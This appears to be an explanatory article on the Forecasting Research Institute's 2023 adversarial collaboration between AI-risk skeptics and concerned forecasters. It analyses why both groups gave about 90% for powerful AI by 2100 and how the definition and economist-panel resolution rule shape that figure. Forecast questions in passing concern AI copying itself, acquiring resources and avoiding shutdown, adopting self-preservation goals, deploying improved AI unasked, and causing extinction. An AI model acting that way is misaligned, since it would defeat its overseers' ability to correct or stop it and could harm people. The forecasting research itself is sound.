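# Powerful AI by 2100: why skeptical and concerned forecasters both gave about 90 percent, and what the definition decides

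## The 2023 study and the two forecasts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether artificial intelligence might destroy humanity. Eleven skeptics thought this very unlikely before 2100, while eleven concerned participants thought it a serious possibility. FRI also asked both groups whether "powerful AI", defined as AI that exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would be developed by 2100. The median skeptic put the chance at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that, at the end of the project, the skeptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.12%, compared with 20% for the concerned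 group.

A median forecast is the middle answer in a group, such as the sixth highest of eleven. It doesn't show how widely the answers vary, but one extreme answer can't move it far, which is useful when answers differ by several orders of magnitude. Both arrival figures are also cumulative probabilities, meaning they give the chance that powerful AI arrives at any time up to 2100. Someone who expects it around 2030 and someone who expects it around 2090 could therefore both answer 90%.

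Some skeptics qualified their forecast, arguing that AI would need strong physical as well as cognitive capabilities before it could do severe harm. They also expected that a "long tail" of tasks would still need humans even after AI could do most cognitive work.

### The tournament that came before

The project grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. According to FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, including domain experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. Participants estimated long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and had incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively.

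Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 and a 3% chance of human extinction from it. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts gave higher figures for every extinction risk, but the difference was much larger for AI than for nuclear weapons or biological threats. Neither group changed its forecasts much after months of discussion. The two groups also often agreed about near-term AI developments, so disagreement about the next few years did not obviously explain the gap.

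Readers offered their own explanations for the results. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to consider them alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who had taken part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird wrote that discussion within the teams seemed to decline during the tournament. If these critics were right, the forecasts of better-chosen participants with more time should move closer together, and FRI designed the 2023 project partly to test this.

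The study used adversarial collaboration, a term introduced by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe it as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Each side has to show that it can state the other's view fairly, and both agree in advance on what evidence would change their views. Because nobody can run a decisive test on the year 2100, FRI asked participants to look for "cruxes", forecasting questions whose answers would shift people's estimates of the long-run risk. Most of these questions were due for an answer by 2030.

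Adversarial collaborations rarely end with one side conceding. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026) studied 29 scholars who had completed 13 such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and about 41% found the matter complicated. The most common outcome was a deeper understanding of the problem, with no clear winner. Those scholars could run studies together, whereas FRI's participants had only arguments and reading about events up to 77 years away. One should therefore probably not make too much of how little FRI's participants converged.

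### Two groups of eleven

FRI chose its skeptics from the tournament's participants. Each had put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%, and the researchers or fellow participants had singled out each of them for collaborating well and giving good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

For the concerned group, the researchers wanted people they expected to put the probability of AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project. They then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew the field, including people from the research organizations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several of these recruits also had strong public records in short-range forecasting, so the split was only roughly between forecasters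 and experts.

The project lasted eight weeks. FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them hourly for up to ten, though some worked longer unpaid. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Part of the difference came from extra material for the skeptics. FRI asked them to read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and related writing on AI risk. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions with AI-risk experts from Google's DeepMind, the British government's Advanced Research + Invention Agency, and Open Philanthropy. The skeptics also generally chose to spend longer on their forecasts and written reasons.

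Every two weeks each participant had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls and left a few unmoderated. Most of the argument took place in writing, on an online forum that also served as a forecasting platform. Moderators opened threads on points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when an exchange turned combative.

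Staff and participants suggested roughly 250 cruxes. Every two weeks, the researchers turned about eleven of the best into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and participants spent ten minutes on each. Participants then studied four questions more closely, spending about an hour on each.

At the end of the study, FRI asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, and their answers matched fairly well. For the skeptical side, concerned participants wrote that killing everyone is hard and that extinction would require many things to go wrong, and skeptics wrote much the same. In one part of their text, Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not cause the dispute, but in their conclusion they call it strong evidence. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because a person can summarize an argument correctly without seeing why its supporters find it compelling,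 and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

### The catastrophe forecasts

The project's main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined such a catastrophe as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" beginning before 2100. A collapse qualified if, for at least a million years, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the human population stayed below one million.

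| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public responded to AI risk that spring, just after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, rather than because of anything a skeptic had told them. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error.

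The definition is so strict that it may have produced the disagreement. A disaster that killed most people but left survivors to rebuild would not count. FRI checked by asking about a lesser event, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The skeptic median rose to 1% and the concerned median to 32%. The ratio between them fell from more than 160 to 32, but the groups still disagreed widely. The strict definition can also mislead readers about a forecaster's overall worry. When Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024) summarized the study on an internet forum in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, a reader named Ryan Greenblatt objected to the focus on extinction. He thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

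The two groups were also less sharply divided than their labels suggest. By the end, the most worried skeptic gave 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group gave 2.4%. Even at the start, three members of the concerned group gave 10% or less, and two skeptics gave more than 1%. Many skeptics disliked being called unworried, and one wrote that they considered a 1% risk high.

### The survey behind the 90 and 88 percent

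The forecasts for powerful AI came from a survey separate from the main question and the search for cruxes. The researchers added it during the project after a participant suggested that FRI ask about a wider range of long-term outcomes. Its first part listed mutually exclusive possible states of the world by 2100. In some, powerful AI leads to extinction or to the loss of half the population. In others, it comes into use and people live well, moderately well or badly. In one, it exists but is not widely used, and in another, nobody develops it.

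For that last outcome, the median forecast was 10% among the skeptics and 12% among the concerned group. The published 90% and 88% for powerful AI arriving are evidently 100% minus these figures. The subtraction is valid because, when the same people answer, the median of "will happen" is always 100% minus the median of "will not happen". The medians for the nine outcomes that involve powerful AI add up to less, about 67% for the skeptics and 75.5% for the concerned group. Medians of separate questions need not sum to 100%, because a different person may give the middle answer to each question.

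Participants also had to assume that nothing other than AI would cause human extinction. A nuclear war or pandemic that ended humanity in 2060 would also prevent powerful AI, so a forecast without this assumption should be lower. The difference is probably small, because most of these forecasters thought such risks were small.

Each group's median fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the other group's answers, which makes it less likely that the two medians were close by luck. Selection does not readily explain the agreement either, because FRI chose these people for disagreeing about catastrophe, and its recruitment rules did not require them to agree about powerful AI's arrival. A more serious doubt is that the skeptics' reading may have influenced their answers, since they spent weeks with material that the concerned side had recommended. Rosenberg and colleagues report only one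 round of this survey, so it cannot show whether the skeptics would have given 90% beforehand.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) also published a peer-reviewed account of the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis*. The 90% and 88% quoted throughout come from the institute's 2024 text, whose appendix sets out the survey question by question.

### What 22 selected people can represent

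FRI picked the 22 participants for their views, seeking articulate people from two ends of a dispute, so they do not represent AI researchers, superforecasters or the public. The skeptic group contained only two domain experts, so the study provides little evidence about AI specialists who doubt the danger. The concerned group came largely through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community, many of whose members already regarded AI as a leading threat. FRI deliberately included few people with middling views. It would therefore be a mistake to average 90% and 88% and call the result "what experts think."

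The skeptics had time to think, were paid for their hours and faced capable opponents, and most of them still held that powerful AI was very likely this century and that an AI-caused existential catastrophe was very unlikely. Although the group was small and selected, it shows that careful people can doubt catastrophe without doubting that powerful AI will arrive. The study is much weaker evidence of how likely powerful AI is. With eleven answers on each side, one change of mind near the middle could move a median by several points, so the two-point difference between the groups is not meaningful.

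Forecasters' past accuracy does not settle the matter, because most evidence about forecasts based on human judgment concerns geopolitical events no more than two years ahead. In one large project that compared superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania and a co-author of the 2023 study, has found with colleagues that experts can beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some types of question, though with much less accuracy than over short periods. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that, for technological change over many decades, "there is no evidence that anyone can do this well."

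The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 near-term questions from the earlier tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and domain experts had done about equally well overall. Those questions covered about the first three years of a period that runs to 2100, and most of the people who answered them were not among the 22 in the later study.

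## What counts as powerful AI in the question

The 90% and 88% forecasts are for "AI that exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in >95% of economically relevant domains." Under the resolution rule, the procedure for settling whether this has happened, a panel of American economists votes on whether AI meets that description. Rosenberg and colleagues supplied no list of domains and no test for an AI to take. A careful forecaster therefore had to consider both what the words mean and how economists would read them, perhaps decades later.

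### Cognitive performance

"Cognitive performance" in the 2023 question covers mental work, such as reading a contract, diagnosing an illness, writing software or deciding whom to hire. It leaves out strength, dexterity and moving about, an omission that some skeptics thought important. The Forecasting Research Institute has since used broader wording in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which surveyed 69 leading economists along with other groups. The survey's fast scenario had AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, according to HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*.

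"Performance" refers to results, so an AI could qualify without being conscious, having its own goals or reasoning the way people do. This helps explain how a skeptic could give a high probability. One skeptic, called "Gus" in the study, doubted that scaling up existing models would produce sentience, and so did not regard superintelligence as inevitable by 2100. Gus could still consistently expect powerful AI, because the definition doesn't mention sentience.

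Price doesn't matter either. An AI that outperformed every lawyer at a cost of $1 million per case would count. The survey listed prohibitive cost as one reason people might not widely use powerful AI.

It is less clear whether one system has to do everything. The statement for the economists begins "AI has exceeded", which seems to cover the whole field, so many specialized programs might together satisfy it. A forecaster who pictured one general system was predicting something harder to achieve. It is also unclear which abilities count as cognitive. Most people would include spotting a tumor on a scan, but they might disagree about steering a car through traffic or calming a frightened patient.

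### Which humans AI has to beat

Most adults can't read X-rays at all, so almost any useful X-ray-reading AI beats the median adult. Beating the median radiologist is harder, and beating the best radiologist, or several specialists conferring, is harder still. An AI that outperformed 60% of radiologists would pass or fail depending on which comparison the judge used. The most natural comparison is probably with the typical worker in the field, whom an employer would otherwise hire, but the question's wording allows the others.

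It is also unclear what tools the humans may use. Spreadsheets already make accountants better at their work, and by 2060 most accountants may work alongside AI. If an accountant and an AI together do better than the AI alone, someone could argue that AI has not yet exceeded human performance. A baseline year would help, but the definition of powerful AI doesn't have one. The researchers did set one elsewhere in the same survey, where they measured population against 2023 levels and compared AI's power over humans with the power humans had over other species in 2023.

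Finally, "exceeds" is stricter than "matches". An AI can't be more accurate than a cashier who never miscounts, so it could exceed the cashier only on speed or cost, if those are part of performance. On a very literal reading, AI would fail to meet the definition in some of the easiest work. The economists would presumably ignore that reading, but the definition depends on their judgment to rule it out.

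### Counting to 95 percent

A "domain" could be an industry, an occupation, a skill or a single task, and the choice can change whether AI counts as powerful. Suppose AI outperforms people at 90% of the tasks in every occupation. If domains are tasks, AI is ahead in 90% of them and doesn't meet the definition. If domains are occupations, AI is ahead in none of them if it must win at every task, but in all of them if winning at most of the tasks is enough.

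The study's text shifts between these meanings. Rosenberg and colleagues summarize the skeptics' view in terms of AI that can do more than 95% of "human cognitive tasks". Doing a task is a lower bar than doing it better than humans, and tasks may not be the same as domains. The participants may have interpreted the definition just as loosely.

"Economically relevant" presumably excludes hobbies and includes most paid work. The term is also unclear for tasks like childcare, which parents do unpaid and nannies do for a wage.

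Even with an agreed list of domains, someone has to decide how much each one counts. For example, an invented economy has 25 domains and 100 workers, who all work the same hours. Eight workers do home care at $12.50 an hour, two are senior managers at $120 an hour, and the other 90 work in the remaining 23 domains at $24 an hour. Together they earn $2,500 an hour.

| Where AI is ahead | Counting domains equally | By hours worked | By wages |
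|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere except home care | 96%, passes | 92%, fails | 96%, passes |
| Everywhere except senior management | 96%, passes | 98%, passes | 90.4%, fails |

Home care is one domain in 25 but takes up 8% of the hours, so failing there matters most when hours are the measure. Senior management takes up 2% of the hours but earns 9.6% of the pay. The same AI could therefore pass or fail depending on whether the definition counts domains, hours or pay.

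If all domains count equally, the result depends on how finely someone has divided them. If a statistician splits home care into care of the old and care of the disabled, the number of domains rises from 25 to 26. An AI that is behind only in those two is now ahead in 24 of 26, or 92.3%, and no longer passes, although neither the AI nor the work has changed.

Weighting by wages has a different problem, because AI can change wages. Suppose that AI is ahead everywhere except home care, and that competition from it cuts pay by 40% in the other 24 domains while home-care pay stays the same. Those domains' share of all wages would fall from 96% to about 93.5%, which is below the threshold, even though AI had become no less capable. An assessor could avoid this by fixing the weights at an earlier year's values, but the question specifies neither the weights nor a year.

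### Plumbing and nursing

The word "cognitive" is hardest to apply to jobs that combine thinking with physical work. A plumber has to work out where a leak is coming from, choose a route for a new pipe, follow the building code and estimate the price, but also reach behind the boiler and feel whether a thread has caught.

A judge could apply the definition by comparing only the thinking each job requires. AI would then exceed human performance in plumbing if its diagnoses and plans were better than a plumber's, even if a person still did the repairs. Alternatively, a judge might exclude plumbing as a non-cognitive domain, so that AI would need to be ahead in more than 95% of a shorter list, made up mostly of desk work. A judge might also require AI to do the whole job, but that would make the word "cognitive" redundant. The first approach seems closest to the text, and it would allow AI to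 count as powerful even if no machine could do a plumber's physical work.

Nursing shows why the thinking in a job is hard to separate from the physical work. An examiner could give an AI and a group of nurses the same patient charts and ask which patients are getting worse. But a nurse made those charts, by noticing that a patient's skin was clammy or that he seemed more confused than the day before, and deciding that this was worth writing down. Knowing what to look for is surely cognitive, but using that knowledge takes someone or something at the bedside. A test on finished charts would favor the AI because it skips this step, while a test on the ward would require the physical abilities that the definition leaves out.

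These ambiguities may matter less for a forecast about 2100 than for one about 2030. Someone who expects AI to surpass the best human experts by 2070 will also expect it to surpass typical workers by then, and can answer 90% on either reading. The ambiguity is a bigger problem when comparing the two groups. A skeptic who imagined software that outperforms the average office worker and a concerned participant who imagined a system better than any specialist could give the same number while expecting very different levels of capability.

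### A vote among economists

The researchers chose the US Economic Experts Panel of the Clark Center for Global Markets, at the University of Chicago's business school, to settle the question. Powerful AI counts as having arrived when more than 60% of the panelists "agree" or "strongly agree" with a statement that AI has met the definition.

The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* mentions regular polls of over 80 economists, but that number includes a separate European panel. For a 2026 poll on AI and jobs, the Clark Center listed 45 US panelists, four of whom did not answer. Nearly all work at leading American universities. The center usually asks them about matters such as tariffs, rent caps and Social Security. They can agree, disagree or answer "uncertain", and they rate their confidence in the answer.

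Sixty percent of 45 is 27, so a Yes needs 28 votes if every member counts. If only the 41 who answered count, 25 votes are enough. "Panelists" could mean either group. The center also publishes a tally weighted by members' confidence, but a rule about the percentage of panelists presumably refers to the unweighted count.

"Uncertain" has the same effect as a No under this rule. With 45 members counted, any 18 who are unsure, opposed or absent can prevent a Yes, and these economists are often unsure about AI. The table shows the US panel's answers to five statements about AI's effects. The first two rows come from the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, apparently from 2023, and give unweighted counts for the 38 members who answered. The third row comes from the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, apparently from late 2025, and the fourth and fifth come from its *AI, Jobs, and Education.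 What Next?* (2026). The last three rows give percentages weighted by confidence.

| Statement about AI | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years of use will substantially raise income growth over the following two decades | 47% (18 votes) | 50% (19) | 3% (1) |
| Its effect on growth will be substantially bigger than the internet's | 21% (8) | 66% (25) | 13% (5) |
| It will substantially raise income growth over the next ten years | 46% | 47% | 8% |
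| It will substantially raise unemployment within ten years | 9% | almost two-thirds | 25% |
| It will reduce the earnings potential of many high-skilled workers | 51% | 36% | 13% |

None of these would have reached 60%. But in 2026, 69% of the panel agreed with another statement, that AI would make the returns to education substantially more uncertain.

People can answer "uncertain" even when they know and care about the subject. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford gave that answer in what appears to be the 2023 poll with a confidence of 10, the highest in the published votes, and commented, "I am confident that this is uncertain." She had seen no analysis of AI's economy-wide effects that convinced her.

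These polls asked for predictions, so they are an imperfect guide to the vote that would matter. That vote would be on whether powerful AI had already arrived, and people can usually be surer about something that has happened than about a prediction. If AI were plainly better than people at almost all mental work, many of the uncertain members would probably agree that it had arrived.

Still, the vote could come years after the event. Researchers would first have to compare AI with people across a very wide range of work. The economists would have to hear of the results, find them convincing and decide for themselves what "domain" and "exceeds" mean. Someone would also have to ask them, since the question sets no schedule for the poll.

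Economists may also look for proof of powerful AI in productivity statistics, where it could be slow to appear. In the Clark Center's poll on growth, Daron Acemoglu of MIT observed that organizations take time to adopt new applications even after someone has perfected them. Chad Syverson of Chicago expected substantial gains but thought early figures would probably understate them.

The effect of a delay depends on when a forecaster expects powerful AI. If the panel needs ten years to recognize it, arrivals in the final decade come too late for a Yes. A forecaster who spreads a 90% chance evenly over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 should then lower the forecast by about 12 points, to 78%. One who expects powerful AI by 2050 would hardly need to change anything.

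The panel could also vote too early, because economists impressed by AI in their own coding and data analysis might agree without evidence about nursing or law. Two comments the Clark Center recorded in the 2026 poll suggest how differently members might judge. Kenneth Judd of Stanford wrote that computers are becoming as smart as people, while Steven Kaplan of Chicago wrote that people will still have to tell AI what to do.

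The rule can't be applied if powerful AI kills everyone before the center can hold a poll. The concerned group considered this a real possibility, with a median forecast of 12% that powerful AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100. A participant who expected extinction soon after AI crossed the threshold can't have been predicting a vote in that case, and must have relied on the ordinary meaning of the words.

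Participants complained about similar problems elsewhere in the project. One question was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Ash, a skeptic, called some of the criteria subjective and could not tell how the judges would rule. Another question was whether research papers would show AI models adopting goals such as self-preservation. Wesley, another participant, said the answer depended so much on who was judging that the forecast was "essentially meaningless".

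Rosenberg and colleagues partly accept this criticism. They acknowledge that poor wording may explain why some questions seemed irrelevant to participants who cared about the underlying issue. They also suggest that questions work less well when the judges clearly belong to one camp and the criteria are not objective. The economists' panel belongs to neither camp, but its members would still have to apply vague criteria.

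### How the 90 and 88 percent arise

The published figures are 100% minus the median forecasts for "Powerful AI is not developed" (10% and 12%), so all ten of the survey's other outcomes count as powerful AI being developed. That includes "other", to which the median skeptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 4%.

Some of the worlds under "other" might contain powerful AI and some might not. A world where a weaker AI caused extinction would belong there, because the listed extinction outcomes all involve powerful AI. So would a world with powerful AI where an unrelated war had killed more than half of humanity. Several skeptics also thought that people and AI might gradually merge in a way that did not fit the project's questions. If none of the "other" worlds contained powerful AI, the forecasts for its arrival would be 89% and 84%. These figures are approximate, because subtracting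 one median from another doesn't give an exact median.

The eleven medians also do not form a single forecast, because they add up to about 78% for the skeptics and 91.5% for the concerned group, not 100%. Medians can fall short of 100% even when each person's answers add up to it. If three people each give 80% to a different one of three outcomes and 10% to each of the others, the median for every outcome is 10%, and the medians add up to only 30%. A reader therefore cannot assign the missing 22 points in the skeptics' column to any of the outcomes.

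Not every median includes all the participants. Five skeptics and two concerned participants left "other" blank when their remaining answers did not add up to exactly 100%. The researchers also discarded one skeptic's answers to four outcomes in which people deploy powerful AI, because that skeptic had responded before the researchers corrected a mistake in the wording. They report no missing answers for "Powerful AI is not developed", so the 90% and 88% appear to be based on all 22 participants.

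The survey's assumption that nothing except AI would cause extinction also still allows for catastrophes short of extinction. A nuclear war that left survivors but destroyed the chip industry for a century could still prevent powerful AI, and forecasters had to include that possibility in the 10% and 12%.

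## Why both groups put arrival by 2100 near 90 percent

The forecasts for powerful AI covered 77 years, longer than AI research had existed as a field in 2023. Both groups thought this was probably enough time, but they expected different things to happen in it. Their reasons come mostly from the project's online debate and closing survey, where they were arguing about how soon AI could become dangerous. Many of the arguments therefore concern systems well beyond the 95% threshold, so applying them to powerful AI takes some care.

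### The concerned group's reasons

Concerned participants pointed to how quickly AI was improving. One of them, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Xander (all participants' names are aliases), wrote that AI was becoming ten times more efficient every two years and gaining another factor of ten from increased spending over the same period. Together, these would multiply the effective computing power behind the leading systems by a hundred every two years. Xander also noted that language models had become useful for writing, programming and answering questions as they got better at predicting text.

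Spending can't keep growing at that rate for long. If the largest training run cost $100 million in 2023, a tenfold rise every two years would bring the cost to $10 trillion by 2033, roughly a tenth of the world's yearly output. The trend therefore mainly supports powerful AI arriving fairly soon. If powerful AI hasn't arrived when spending levels off, a forecaster needs other reasons to expect it later in the century.

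The group also thought that researchers already had most of the methods they needed. Ume expected that people could build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every relevant domain, by cleverly combining existing techniques. Ume thought this would take more than extra computing power, but no fundamental breakthrough. Anyone who expects existing methods to lead to superintelligence should also expect them to lead to powerful AI. Zoe thought that current models already worked enough like human thinking that adding some machinery for long-term planning, and more senses, might produce something close to a person.

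Finally, they expected AI to speed up AI research. Xander described a feedback loop in which AI takes over research tasks, the research produces more capable AI, and the new AI takes over more of the tasks. Xander also thought that AI researchers would cost much less than human ones. The loop will make powerful AI arrive sooner only if AI becomes good at research before it becomes good at nearly everything else. That seems plausible, since much of the work is programming, but research could turn out to be among the last things AI masters.

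The group's median forecast still gave a 12% chance that powerful AI would not arrive by 2100. Xander acknowledged in the final survey that comparisons between AI and the human brain might underestimate how hard artificial general intelligence (AGI) is to build. Participants used "AGI" without an agreed definition.

### How the skeptics reached 90 percent

The skeptics also took recent progress seriously. When FRI asked them for the best arguments on the concerned side, Hank, Eve and James all mentioned that AI had improved faster than people had predicted, and James added that there was reason to expect this to continue. They were describing their opponents' case, so they may not have found it fully convincing.

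Two skeptics raised their forecasts of an AI catastrophe during the project partly because 77 years is a long time. One wrote that current models were very far from general intelligence that could threaten humanity's existence, but that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over such a long period. This reasoning applies more strongly to the arrival of powerful AI, which requires less than a catastrophe does.

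Rosenberg and colleagues write that the skeptics thought existing technology was enough to make powerful AI highly likely this century. The only evidence they give is the 90% forecast. But a skeptic could have answered 90% while expecting current methods to fail, if they thought someone would probably invent better ones by 2100.

Several skeptics doubted current methods. Gus thought sentience would take new conceptual breakthroughs. Hank saw "no clear path" from existing models to general intelligence, and James wrote that AGI is much harder than experts think. In follow-up calls, two skeptics said they expected limited gains from training AI on text and would change their views if AI could learn from sensory data as people do.

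Much of this, including Gus's point about sentience, is consistent with a 90% forecast if we distinguish powerful AI from superintelligence. Blake thought people could probably build AI capable of inventing extinction-level technology someday, but probably not within 77 years. The skeptics who worried about training data doubted that AI would become fully competitive in all domains, but the definition allows it to fall short in almost 5% of them.

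The distinction is less helpful with Hank and James, because general intelligence sounds much closer to powerful AI than to superintelligence. Hank's doubt is still compatible with a high forecast, since researchers who had no clear path in 2023 could find one by 2060. James's doubt may be compatible with one too, because if experts expect AGI in 2040 and it takes twice as long as they think, it still arrives well before 2100. However, James said in a call that the danger would look substantially different in the 22nd century or later, partly because AGI or superintelligence would take longer to develop. This suggests James may have doubted that even AGI would arrive by 2100.

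Some skeptics may have given forecasts much lower than the group's median of 90%. With eleven answers, at least six must have been 90% or more, but the other five could have been any lower figure. The distinction between powerful AI and superintelligence probably explains why most of the group could be confident about powerful AI and doubtful about superintelligence, but it doesn't have to explain every skeptic's answer.

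### What the selection of skeptics implies

FRI's 1% limit for skeptics applied only to their forecasts of extinction from AI. If only powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, the chance of one by 2100 is

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI arrives) × P(catastrophe, given that it arrives).

Dividing the concerned group's 20% catastrophe forecast by its 88% arrival forecast gives about a 23% risk of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives. For the skeptics, dividing 0.12% by 90% gives about 0.13%, or one in 750. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions, but they show that nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

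FRI's rule for skeptics, a total risk below 1%, probably selected mostly people who doubted that powerful AI would kill everyone, because it is much harder to get below 1% by doubting that powerful AI will arrive. Someone who accepted the concerned group's 23% conditional risk would have had to put the chance of arrival below about 4.4%, which is an extreme forecast for a 77-year period.

The way the concerned group was selected also made low arrival forecasts unlikely. Someone who gives a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe can't give powerful AI a much lower chance of arriving without contradicting themselves. Still, a participant on either side could have said 50% and remained eligible, so the high medians reflect what participants believed about AI progress.

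### The same total with different dates

Both groups could give the same probability of powerful AI by 2100 and still differ by decades on when they expect it. If it has the same chance, p, of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, the chance that it arrives within the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 is 1 − (1 − p)^77. This equals 90% when p is just over 2.9%. At that rate, the cumulative probability passes 50% after about 23 years, so the median arrival date is 2046.

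But few people would expect the yearly chance to stay constant. Someone who thinks current methods will probably work, but that progress will slow sharply if they don't, might give a high yearly chance until 2050 and a low one afterwards. Someone who expects decades of work on missing ideas would do the reverse. The table shows an invented example of each alongside the constant rate.

| Yearly chance of arrival | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2075 | By 2100 | Median date |
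|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% until 2050, then 0.7% | 40% | 86% | 88% | 90% | 2033 |
| Just over 2.9% throughout | 19% | 55% | 79% | 90% | 2046 |
| 0.5% until 2060, then 5.2% | 3% | 13% | 62% | 90% | 2070 |

All three forecasters would have given FRI the same answer, but their estimates of the chance of powerful AI by 2050 range from 86% in the top row to 13% in the bottom row.

The only date participants were asked to forecast was the year when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, not the year when powerful AI would arrive. The median was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. AI could hardly displace humans before it outperformed them at most mental work, so the typical concerned participant probably expected powerful AI by 2045 at the latest. We can infer much less from the skeptics' median, because someone who expects displacement in 2450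 could expect powerful AI in 2040 or in 2090.

In another part of the survey, FRI asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The groups gave similar probabilities over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics, but their timing was very different. The concerned group put 35% before 2100, while the skeptics put 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% between 2200 and 3023. These medians don't add up exactly either. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the study, says in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that the groups strongly disagree about when AI will become dangerous. Karger also suspects that they may have had different ideas of how capable AI would be once it met the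 definition of powerful AI.

The forecasts for 2030 give some further hints about timing. The table shows each group's median for several AI developments.

| Development by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous open mathematics problems | 10% | 20% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% |
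| AI alone writes five published review articles and five top-ten apps | 20% | 5% |
| AI assembles a complex model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% |
| The computing needed for top results in a major AI field falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% |
| AI, without being asked, creates and deploys AI that is better at writing AI software | 10% | 2% |

The skeptics were slightly more optimistic than the concerned group about AI's performance on hard, well-defined problems in coding and mathematics, but much more doubtful about its ability to complete whole projects, handle objects or improve itself. Since powerful AI requires broad ability, this suggests that many skeptics expected it later than the concerned group did. The evidence is thin, because these were ten-minute forecasts and as few as five members of the concerned group answered some of them.

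### What a panel said in 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a panel that FRI has since asked directly about dates. The panel defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming arrival before 2100, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047.

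The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. An expert with these forecasts gives an 80% chance that it does, and a 50% chance that, if so, it arrives by 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so these forecasts don't mean that experts expect AGI by then.

The date by which this expert thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived comes later. A 50% chance overall corresponds to 62.5% of the cases in which AGI arrives, because 0.5 divided by 0.8 is 0.625. If the expert spread the later half of those cases evenly between 2050 and 2100, the 50% date would be around 2062. This is approximate because the calculation treats two medians as one person's answers.

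The experts' 80% is lower than the 90% and 88% from 2023, but they were forecasting something harder, so the lower figure doesn't mean they are more doubtful about AI. In the 2023 study, AI could count as powerful if it outperformed most professionals in 96% of domains and lagged in the rest. The panel's definition requires AI to beat even very good professionals in every non-physical occupation.

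### How accurate these forecasters have been about AI

Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, so it matters whether superforecasters have predicted AI well. One early test came from the 2022 tournament, where they expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, in 2035. The tournament's experts expected it in 2030. In July 2025, about ten years earlier than the superforecasters had expected, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold-medal score.

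A single large miss may not be typical, and in FRI's review of the tournament, the superforecasters did about as well as the experts overall. But more recent forecasts have missed in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to FRI's panel, compared many forecasts with about 18 months of results. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

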